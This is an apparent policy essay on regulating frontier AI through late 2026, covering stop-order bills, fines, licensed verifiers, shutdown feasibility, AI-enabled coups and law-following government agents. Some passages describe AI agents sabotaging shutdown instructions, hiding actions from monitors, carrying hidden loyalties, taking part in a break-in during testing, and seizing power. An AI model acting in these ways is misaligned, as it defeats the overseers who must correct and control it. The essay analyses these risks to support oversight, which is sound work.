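The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill proposed in 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. This power looks strong but could fail, because officials would need to know which developer to ask, and the ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the company. A company could ignore the law for years if it kept its best system in-house. New York's law makes it easier to identify developers by requiring large ones to register, but the register doesn't list their internal models.

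Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a system does. A duty could begin when a company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. That would suit an intelligence explosion, because a model that writes its successor's training code would be covered whatever the company called it. But officials would depend on the company to tell them what the model does. A limit on the total compute used to run a model internally would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless translation system and miss a small, dangerous research model.

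### How a company can withdraw a promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to stop training if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade others of the risk. US politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had promised for very capable models were extremely hard for one company to achieve alone. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

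The last reason is serious, but it applies to almost any safety promise that requires a sacrifice. A commitment to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to abandon it. Anthropic broke no rule by changing its policy, and it made the change publicly. Outsiders could object, but nobody could hold the company to the earlier version.

The same reasoning supports a legal duty. Suppose two companies would each accept a three-month pause if the other paused too. Neither can rely on the other's promise, because each could gain a three-month lead by breaking its own. A statute that covers both can solve this if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the value of that lead. It would not restrain a foreign developer, so verification between states is a separate condition.

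SB 53 makes some promises binding by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each company still writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It would then be legally bound by the weaker version. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by letting a federal official set minimum requirements.

Voluntary measures can still work. OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the training of its next model, although no US statute required either. A company can act on a new danger faster than a legislature can, but the public can't count on the company to make the same choice when it has more to lose.

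### Fines compared with revenue

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that somebody detects and punishes the violation, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. The chance of punishment therefore has to exceed G ÷ F. If the gain is larger than the fine, even certain punishment won't deter.

An early version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million, which lawmakers reduced, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final limit is $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $10 million in about 80 minutes.

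Suppose this company can gain $100 million (an invented figure) by secretly skipping a safety assessment that would delay its next model by two weeks. The comparison shows how much depends on how a law calculates its fines.

| Penalty | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 90 days at $1 million a day | $90 million | No chance is high enough |
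| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 180 days | $180 million | 56% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of $65 billion | $1.95 billion | 5% |

Daily fines have the advantage of growing while a company hides a violation. Fines set as a percentage of turnover grow with the company, but the EU calculates them from the previous financial year. If a company's revenue rose tenfold in a year, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover would be 0.3% of this year's. A fast enough intelligence explosion could therefore shrink even the largest fine in the table relative to what the company stands to gain.

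These are maximum fines, and a regulator may impose far less. The formula leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of staff, any of which could hurt a company more than a $1 million fine. It therefore overstates how tempting a violation would be, particularly for a company that depends on a reputation for safety.

For internal use, the low chance of detection may be the bigger weakness. An internal model lacks the users who complain about a product and the researchers who test it. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) describes the same problem on a small scale. August, who audits AI systems, found that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records without needing to. The engineers fixed the fault, but nobody made an official record of it because no rule required one. If a company keeps no record of its near misses, a regulator can't find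 them by demanding its files, and whistleblowers may be the only source.

Kwon and Casper list penalties that would be harder to treat as a business expense. A regulator could stop a company from releasing products until it complied with the rules on internal use, or hold executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresented what an internal system could do. An executive who could lose her career or go to prison would probably take a small chance of discovery more seriously than a company weighing only the financial cost.

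A rule that relies on payment after the harm can't make a company take the full danger of its work into account. If its AI caused $5 trillion in damage, the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid, and its owners would lose no more than in an ordinary bankruptcy. This is the main argument for a power to stop the work before it causes harm.

### Two proposed powers to stop a model

Members of Congress introduced two bills containing such powers on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a broad bill on frontier AI that includes a stop power. The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with shutdowns, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains its terms.

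| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Which developers | Any that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those whose system used over $100 million of compute, is available to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year |
| Test | A present or impending risk of a catastrophe | An incident that has already happened |
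| What the order can restrict | Development, release or internal use, in whole or in part | User access, compute, single capabilities or the whole model |
| Review | A fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then the courts | A request to reconsider within 48 hours, then the courts |
| Fine for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day; a crime if wilful | Up to $20 million a day |

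Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order lasts 45 days, and the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close to wait. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Each order must state what would end it.

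These safeguards make it harder to shut down a company on a hunch, but the test fits an intelligence explosion poorly. If a company's automated researchers made its progress ten times faster and nobody inside could follow their work, that alone wouldn't meet the test. The Secretary would still have to find a present or impending risk of a particular kind of incident, and the clearest evidence might arrive only when little time was left. Neither bill contains the sort of speed limit Amodei wants.

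The Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds for harm. The government could act after unintended AI conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also act when there was no damage, if a model had sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hidden its actions from a monitoring system. Any order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to reduce the model's computing power or disable one capability.

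But the bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. One of the two OpenAI models involved was still in internal testing, and the bill applies only to systems that a company has offered to outside users. Anadolu Agency adds that the emergency provisions generally concern behaviour outside structured tests, whereas the break-in began during an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and even development, so it is much better suited to a period when companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

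Daily fines would not always make a company obey. A developer earning $65 billion a year makes about $178 million a day, nearly nine times the Kill Switch Act's largest daily fine. If it expected to lose its lead to a rival by shutting down, it might choose to pay the fine instead. Then the FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties would probably matter more than its fines.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

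Neither bill was law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be eligible for a floor vote in December. The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins must be reintroduced.

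*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. This would address the largest gap in the July text, which had no duty specific to AI systems that help build their successors.

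Trahan's revision would also override only less strict state laws, whereas the original would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes, as several analysts have, that the original would displace state laws before the federal system was ready. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, so some duties that already bind them in California could lapse in the meantime.

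A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, by Lau and colleagues' count. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, but 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to survive a veto. Wiblin, who presents the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants AI development to slow down, thinks a strong standalone bill will struggle to win that much support. He sees signs of broader support for incident reporting and kill switches, and suggests adding AI measures to bills that keep the government running, which are hard for a president to veto.

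### Dean Ball's case against detailed standards

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that governments should impose technical safety standards on frontier developers yet. But in his February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he concedes that the public relies mostly on faith in the companies. The US then had no safety or security standards for frontier models and no specific legal limits on what a company could do with systems produced by recursive self-improvement.

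Ball also takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. In his cautious scenario, automated research brings noticeably better models every one or two months. In his most dramatic scenario, it leads to superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He thinks the outcome will probably fall between these, and that the uncertainty is the most important fact for policymakers.

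He favors waiting because he does not believe that officials could now design standards that improve on what developers already do, and he thinks a bad attempt would probably make safety worse. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible and desirable. For example, a rule that required people to read every line of AI-written code might occupy the reviewers a company needed for better automated checks.

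Ball wants private auditing under public supervision. In his view, California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish safety plans, but no one checks whether the companies follow them. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without an audit, which would give investors no good reason to believe the figures. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model under SB 53, people argued online about whether the company had complied.

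Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, a figure he got by having an AI system analyse official data. At that rate, a developer with $65 billion in revenue would spend up to $65 million a year. That is much more than a $1 million fine but small compared with the cost of building the models.

The analogy has a weakness, because financial auditors have accounting principles to work from. An AI auditor who checks a company only against its own plan could approve a company that promised very little and did it. Ball sees companies' freedom to write different plans as a strength while nobody knows which safeguards are best. His argument is reasonable for technical methods but less persuasive for basic duties, such as telling the truth in a report or notifying the government of an escape, because a legislature can set a 72-hour deadline without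 knowing how to align a superintelligent system.

August proposes rules of that kind: registration of frontier models before release, incident reports by a fixed legal deadline, and independent audits that include testing environments. None of them specifies how a company must build its models. They are compatible with most of Ball's argument, although they would require legislators to decide what counts as an incident.

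Waiting also carries a risk that Ball's essay doesn't remove. If advanced AI makes better standards possible, legislators might have only months to adopt them, while the companies' power is growing fastest. A law could instead create the regulator, the reporting duties and the right of access now, and leave the technical tests for later. Transformer reports that in July Ball told critics who attributed his views to OpenAI that his posts did not represent the company's thinking. His argument deserves an answer on its merits either way, since a badly chosen standard could do harm.

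In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a related concern. He fears that companies that might have competed on safety would do only the minimum the government requires. That could happen, particularly if the standard is a fixed list of features. But competition had not given any company a binding duty to pause, and Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its own commitment to do so.

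### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act is meant to give private auditors a public standard without writing their tests into law. Large developers would pay for an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether those frameworks were good enough.

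A verifier would need a federal licence. To get one, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would keep its methods up to date. The government could revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible stop order.

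This would be a clear improvement on evaluation by invitation, because a developer could not refuse access or keep a critical report from the government. It could still choose which licensed verifier to hire, so verifiers might compete by being lenient. The bill addresses this risk with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual government study of whether the market remains independent.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, says the bill would make verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The bill text from the US House of Representatives only partly supports this. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, not just carelessness.

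One argument for this immunity is that without it, one disaster could bankrupt any verifier, so few organisations would enter the market. Under the licensing rule, a verifier could keep its licence after a failure by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A less obvious drawback of this rule is that verifiers might protect themselves by listing every weakness they could think of, and the serious warning could be the 80th of 200 recommendations.

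The standard itself is also loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a verifier expects $200 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the true chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $300 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently tell 1% from 3% for a new kind of AI system, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

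The bill's timetable may be too slow for the scenario it is meant to cover. Wiblin points to growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and that licence came three months after the rules, companies would have until late November 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029.

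Fathom also wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the current draft, the government could punish a company for refusing to hire a verifier or respond to its report. It would have much less power over a company that responds but disagrees with the recommendations and doesn't follow them. A binding order to fix a specific weakness by a certain date would be stronger than a recommendation but less drastic than a shutdown.

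### Could a company carry out a stop order?

In the simplest case, a model runs only on computers that its developer controls. The developer can block new requests, cancel users' access, stop the agents already running and cut off the model's computing power. The Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep these abilities ready, and to be able to move customers to an earlier model or a backup system. The government would send the company an order rather than operate a switch itself, and could then check compliance through operating data, audits or visits.

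Thierer thinks it very unlikely that officials could use such a power immediately in a real emergency. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports his view. A FRONTIER Act order has to identify the developer and the model, but during that attack not even OpenAI had realised that its own agents were involved, so the Secretary would not have known whom to order to stop. The power would have been more useful afterwards, to keep similar tests from restarting before investigators understood what had happened.

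A shutdown also can't depend on the AI's cooperation. One of the Kill Switch Act's triggers is an AI that sabotages an instruction to shut down, so the company would need a shutdown method that the AI cannot change, such as cutting power to the machines or disconnecting them from the network. Staff would need the authority and physical access to do this if the AI had taken over the normal controls.

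The power to stop a model depends on security that keeps its weights in one place. If a developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, an order to the developer does not affect the copies on other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act would bind affiliates and others in the US who knowingly helped the developer evade an order, but it could not shut down a server in another country.

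A company that automates its research may use the same model to do the research, monitor its agents and defend its network. An order to switch off every copy of that model could leave agents built on other models unmonitored. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to particular uses, so the Secretary could halt the research but keep the monitoring and network defense running. If the model itself were the danger, the company would need monitors that don't depend on it.

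Companies could practise shutdowns to find out whether they work. The Secretary of Commerce cannot learn from a promise or a statute whether a shutdown would take five minutes or two days. A regulator could order a company to stop one research cluster at a randomly chosen hour and measure how long the last agent took to stop. The company would lose some computing time, and its staff would learn which services failed without the model.

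## How the overseers would be held to account

A regulator that can order a company to switch off its research agents can also choose which company gets the order. The stronger the power, the more a government could gain by misusing it. Officials might spare a company whose owner supports the president, hide a test their own staff had botched, or use the models they oversee to keep themselves in office. To be accountable under Bovens's definition, the overseer must therefore answer to a forum of its own, such as a court, a legislature or an auditor.

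### How AI could concentrate power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, inside a government or an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. The argument has three premises: AI can replace the people whose cooperation a ruler now needs, a few people can have exclusive access to the strongest systems, and AI systems can have secret loyalties.

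The premise about cooperation rests on the fact that nobody takes over a country alone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that an aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. They may also talk. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officials, each with a 1% chance of telling a judge or a reporter. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If AI agents do most of the work and the plot needs only 50 people, the chance rises to 0.99^50, or about 61%. Real officials influence one another, so the true numbers would differ, but a smaller conspiracy is much easier to keep secret. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government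 spoke up. They expect developers to build government AI systems to keep secrets.

A sudden military takeover using AI agents is less likely in the near future because agents work through computers, while a coup needs people with guns. Governments also adopt software slowly, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter concede that AI has yet to transform the US executive branch. These limits offer less protection against quieter abuses. An agent doesn't need soldiers to pick which critics to investigate, or to hack a rival politician without revealing who sent it. In a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI could expand a president's control through existing legal powers and with today's tools, without superintelligence.

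Exclusive access is the premise that depends most on an intelligence explosion. A company's leaders, or a few officials, might have a far stronger model than anyone else before the public knew it existed. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people could use it to persuade key decision-makers one by one. So far, though, AI capabilities have spread quickly. The same paper cites a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If research moved ten times faster, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. An unreleased model would be even further ahead.

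A chief executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign spy might give a model a hidden loyalty by training it to serve one person's interests while behaving normally in tests. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. There is no public case of anyone doing this to a system in real use, and the person responsible would have to fool colleagues as well as auditors. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an experiment in which four teams tried to find a concealed goal that researchers had trained into a model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's weights or training data, failed. The result is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but a government department that rents a model over the internet would be in the position of the team that failed. The teams also had the advantage of knowing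 that something was wrong with the model.

A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, because few people would be left to control it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes matters worse for everyone else, since even a failed attempt could give a misaligned system a chance to take power.

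The three premises do not all have to be true. A president whose AI agents openly obeyed every order would not need hidden loyalties, and a company chief whose secretly loyal models ran an army's communications might not need exclusive access to anything. But every version requires AI to replace a large share of the people who could refuse, so the danger should grow as governments automate their own work.

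### The US testing agency in 2026

CAISSI, which was called CAISI until the autumn, tests frontier models for the US government. It is part of the Commerce Department, and neither the AI companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describe a difficult year:

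- In April the White House removed the agency's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic was part of the reason.
- In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the agency's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation.
- In June the administration stopped the agency from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking why in August.
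- Burns's successor resigned after a few months. In November the agency still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

The agency also moved closer to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three of the agency's senior officials would work there under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the adviser and the director to help manage the agency. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. All these accounts rest on unnamed sources.

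There is a reasonable case for the move. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the agency's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. The agency has $10 million a year and no powers, so it has little to lose, and the Associated Press notes that some people expect it to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

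Critics fear that officials might alter or mute the agency's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, decided in secret at the executive's discretion. The mission of the president's new Super Intelligence Force adds to this worry. The force must keep the United States ahead in AI as well as protect Americans, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). One of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, among the few bodies that could punish a company for falsely claiming to honour the White House Accord.

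Congress could make the agency more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write its duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have authorised $100 million. OpenAI has also asked for more funding and support for it. A statute would make the agency harder to abolish, but a president could still replace its director or ignore its results. Congress might try to forbid presidents from dismissing the director without good cause, though O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter note that the Supreme Court is moving towards the view that the president controls the whole executive branch. A legal duty to publish every assessment by a fixed date looks more durable, because it would apply whoever ran the agency.

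### The Mythos and Fable restrictions

The testers at CAISSI seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to place export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, although they had apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including his former AI czar David Sacks, his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders. The Commerce Secretary appears to have mattered less, although his department formally made the decision. The Treasury Secretary and the chief of staff later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

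Supporters of the move to the White House can argue that this happens when the people who understand a model are absent from the decision. Opponents can reply that if business leaders were able to sway the decision, evaluators working beside the decision-makers would face the same pressure.

The episode does not prove favouritism. The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and Mythos was good enough at hacking that a real security concern was plausible. But Anthropic's rivals stood to gain from the restrictions, and the administration had recently dismissed an official partly because of his link to Anthropic. In June it also stopped publishing the assessments that might have shown whether the models were unusually dangerous. The public therefore could not tell whether the restrictions were a justified emergency measure or the result of a grudge.

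### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work on a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million, as implied by two press comparisons with the American agency, CAISSI. Transformer reports that AISI's budget is almost six times CAISSI's, which includes a loan that raises it to about $15 million this year. The Associated Press reports that AISI's budget is about eight times CAISSI's regular $10 million.

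| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Small, with respected technical experts | More than three times as many |
| Power over companies | None | No direct regulatory powers |
| Links to the centre of government | Informal reporting to the White House | Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI |
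| Published findings | No new assessments since June | Several weaknesses credited to it in developers' system cards |

AISI also has close ties to government security agencies. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from the UK's communications intelligence agency, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties have not stopped its findings from reaching the public. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable all list weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. In August, AISI also published a report it could have withheld, on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing.

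The comparison makes Britain look slightly better than it should, because most of the companies AISI tests are American and British ministers have fewer national champions to protect. AISI also cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or fix a weakness. But the British example suggests that the halt to publication is a more serious problem for CAISSI than its new reporting line, since a tester can advise the president and still publish its findings.

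### A stop order that spares one company

The favouritism that Chan and colleagues fear could work like this. Suppose four companies, A to D, have automated their research, and each has a model that fails the same containment test. Citing an impending catastrophe, the Commerce Secretary orders A, B and C to stop, but not D, whose owner is a friend of the president.

If research is moving ten times faster than today, a 45-day order lets D make as much progress as would take about 15 months at today's pace, while its rivals stand still. If the Secretary then adds a 90-day order, D's gain grows to about 3.7 years. The order may also be correct about A, B and C. In that case, a court that asked only whether Company A's model was dangerous would uphold the order and miss the abuse, which is that it spares D.

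| Safeguard | What it would do | How officials could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Let outsiders see that the reason for stopping A also applies to D | Classify the test results |
| Court review | Let a judge demand the evidence and correct the order | Plead national security, and gain ten weeks of progress for D with each week of delay |
| Time limits | Force the Secretary to justify the order again | Renew it, or let it lapse once D is far ahead |
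| Notice to the legislature | Give the president's opponents the facts, in a closed briefing if necessary | Rely on a friendly majority to do nothing |
| Equal treatment | Make the order cover every company that meets the same test | Never test D, or pick a test that D passes |

Publishing reasons and notifying the legislature mainly expose the favouritism. A rule requiring equal treatment could prevent it, but only if somebody has tested D. A testing agency would therefore need to examine every large developer on the same schedule and give the results to Congress before any emergency. The Secretary could then not overlook D's failure or invent a new test for the occasion. Publishing all the results on a single date would serve the same purpose, except where the details were dangerous.

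Courts would also need a suitable remedy. A judge who finds an order discriminatory might cancel it, which here would restart three dangerous models. Extending the order to D would be safer, and the judge could also make D stop for as long as its rivals had. A company that expected this would have much less reason to lobby for an exemption.

Export controls are a poor basis for safeguards of this kind. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts set aside arbitrary federal agency decisions. If the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 Act for Mythos and Fable, as it usually does for export controls, Anthropic would have lacked its most obvious route to court, though it could still have raised constitutional objections. The stop-power bills in Congress do provide for court review. If a government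 can choose between a stop law and export controls, it may choose export controls because they have fewer safeguards, so a new law would need to say which power officials must use.

### Published specifications for government AI

A government that restrains AI companies will probably use AI itself. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on banning government use of AI, but they give reasons to doubt a ban. AI could improve public services, foreign rivals may adopt it anyway, and officials may need trusted AI systems to monitor the untrusted ones that companies build.

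Chan and colleagues suggest that governments share key information about their AI systems with the public, including the model specification. This document sets out how a model should behave, such as whose instructions take priority and what it must refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs. If the specification for a government system required it to follow the president's orders even when they violated a court ruling, people could read that and object.

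The US military, by contrast, has become less open about its AI work. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts have urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as it did under its old name.

A published specification describes how a system should behave, but the system may behave differently. Training is imperfect, an official can add secret instructions later, and a hidden loyalty would not appear in the text. Auditors would have to test the system in use against the specification.

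### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want certain government jobs open only to "law-following" AI agents, which are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the danger, a prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. The warden wants to punish him for a disrespectful remark, so he forges a doctor's note, and the pharmacist withholds the medicine. Today the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI agent, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the pharmacist acted on a forged note, and in some states the government itself is immune.

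Because lawsuits against governments are a weak deterrent, O'Keefe and colleagues want to require an AI agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before it takes a job in which breaking the law would threaten life or liberty. Courts could also set aside government decisions that came from an agent without such safeguards.

A high score for refusing illegal orders might offer less protection than it seems to. Suppose an agent refuses 999 of every 1,000 illegal orders. If each attempt is independent, an official who rewords the same order 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting it through. A human officer would probably report the official after the second or third attempt. A law-following agent would therefore need to remember refusals and alert someone outside the chain of command.

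It also matters who tells the agent what the law is. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that guide the executive branch, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the office needs reform to keep it from approving harmful uses of AI through biased opinions. An agent that accepted such an opinion would treat an unlawful order as lawful and carry it out.

Existing law also leaves gaps because legislators wrote it for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when a person does them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an official may read one citizen's public posts, but an AI agent could read every citizen's posts every day. Many offences also depend on intent, which courts cannot easily attribute to a machine.

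*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that unless outsiders can verify compliance, the policy may reward systems that only appear to follow the law. This is a serious problem when models can recognise tests. A law-following agent would still be better than an openly obedient one, since a plotter would have to retrain or deceive it, and either could leave evidence. But it could not stop a legal power grab. If a legislature voted a president unlimited emergency powers, the agent would have no grounds to refuse.

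### Logs that show tampering

Governments could also keep records of what their AI agents do in a form that reveals later changes. In the usual design, software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it. If an official edits the 40th entry, its fingerprint changes and so does every one after it. A court or another body outside the department keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint. The official can still rewrite the log, but the new version won't match that copy.

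Such a log would help with the attribution problem that O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter raise, because it could link a hacking attack to the department whose agent carried it out. It would not record an agent run on an unlisted computer. It also could not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and it would be useless if nobody had the right to read it. Even a perfect log might not deter a president who expected the courts to ignore the evidence.

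### Capable AI for courts, legislatures and the public

If AI makes the executive faster and better informed, the bodies that check the executive may need AI too. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government systems could automatically comply with court orders, send live updates to congressional committees or report abuses to Congress on their own. They also suggest that AI tools might help Congress negotiate and draft laws quickly, and that an AI auditor might inspect government systems without revealing secrets. Chan and colleagues would add timely access for citizens and civil society, so that people outside government could detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI.

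Speed is the best argument for these proposals. An agency with thousands of AI agents could cancel a million people's benefits overnight, and a judge who needs a week to read the papers could only order the agency to repair the damage afterward. With AI help, the judge might understand the case in an hour. Automatic compliance would then make the agents obey her order at once, unless the agency had switched that feature off. The court would therefore need its own way to confirm that the agents had stopped.

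Members of Congress often side with a president of their own party, and software that finds an abuse in seconds will not make them more willing to hold a hearing. The executive branch also controls most of the records that an outside AI system would need to read.

If the White House, Congress and the courts all used one company's model, a single hidden loyalty in that model could compromise all three. Each branch could buy from a different developer and have its own experts examine the model's weights and training data, which the successful teams in the Anthropic experiment had access to. But only a few companies build frontier models, and during an intelligence explosion only one might have a model that could keep up with the government's.

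## Whether rival states could verify an agreement

A court can order its own government to open its records but has no power over a rival state's data centres. If the United States and China agreed to slow automated AI research, each would have to check for itself whether the other had done so. International verification means giving each side enough confidence that the other is complying, without making either reveal its secrets. If verification fails, a country that keeps its promise may lose the lead to one that doesn't, as Vinge warned in 1993.

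A state could be confident enough to rely on an agreement while being far from certain that its rival was complying. It could tolerate a rival secretly using 500 AI chips if that were too few to change who was ahead, but it would need to detect 50,000 early enough to respond. The need for secrecy also limits which verification methods states could use, because an inspector who could copy a model's weights might do more harm than the violation she was looking for.

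### What an agreement could limit

An agreement might limit the size of training runs, the compute used for automated AI research, or the rate at which capabilities grow. The table lists these limits from easiest to hardest to observe.

| Limit | What inspectors could measure | How a state could hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Heavy use of thousands of chips for months | Split the run among small sites, or train on hidden chips |
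| Compute for automated AI research | Total chip use and, with deeper access, what the chips were doing | Describe research agents as ordinary commercial software |
| Rate of capability growth | Test scores of the models a state presents | Keep the best model hidden, or train a model to score badly |

Automated research is harder to spot than a training run because much of it looks like ordinary commercial use. An agent that designs training methods and an agent that writes accounting software are both finished models running on chips. Power readings may show whether a data centre is developing models or running them, but they are too coarse to distinguish the two agents.

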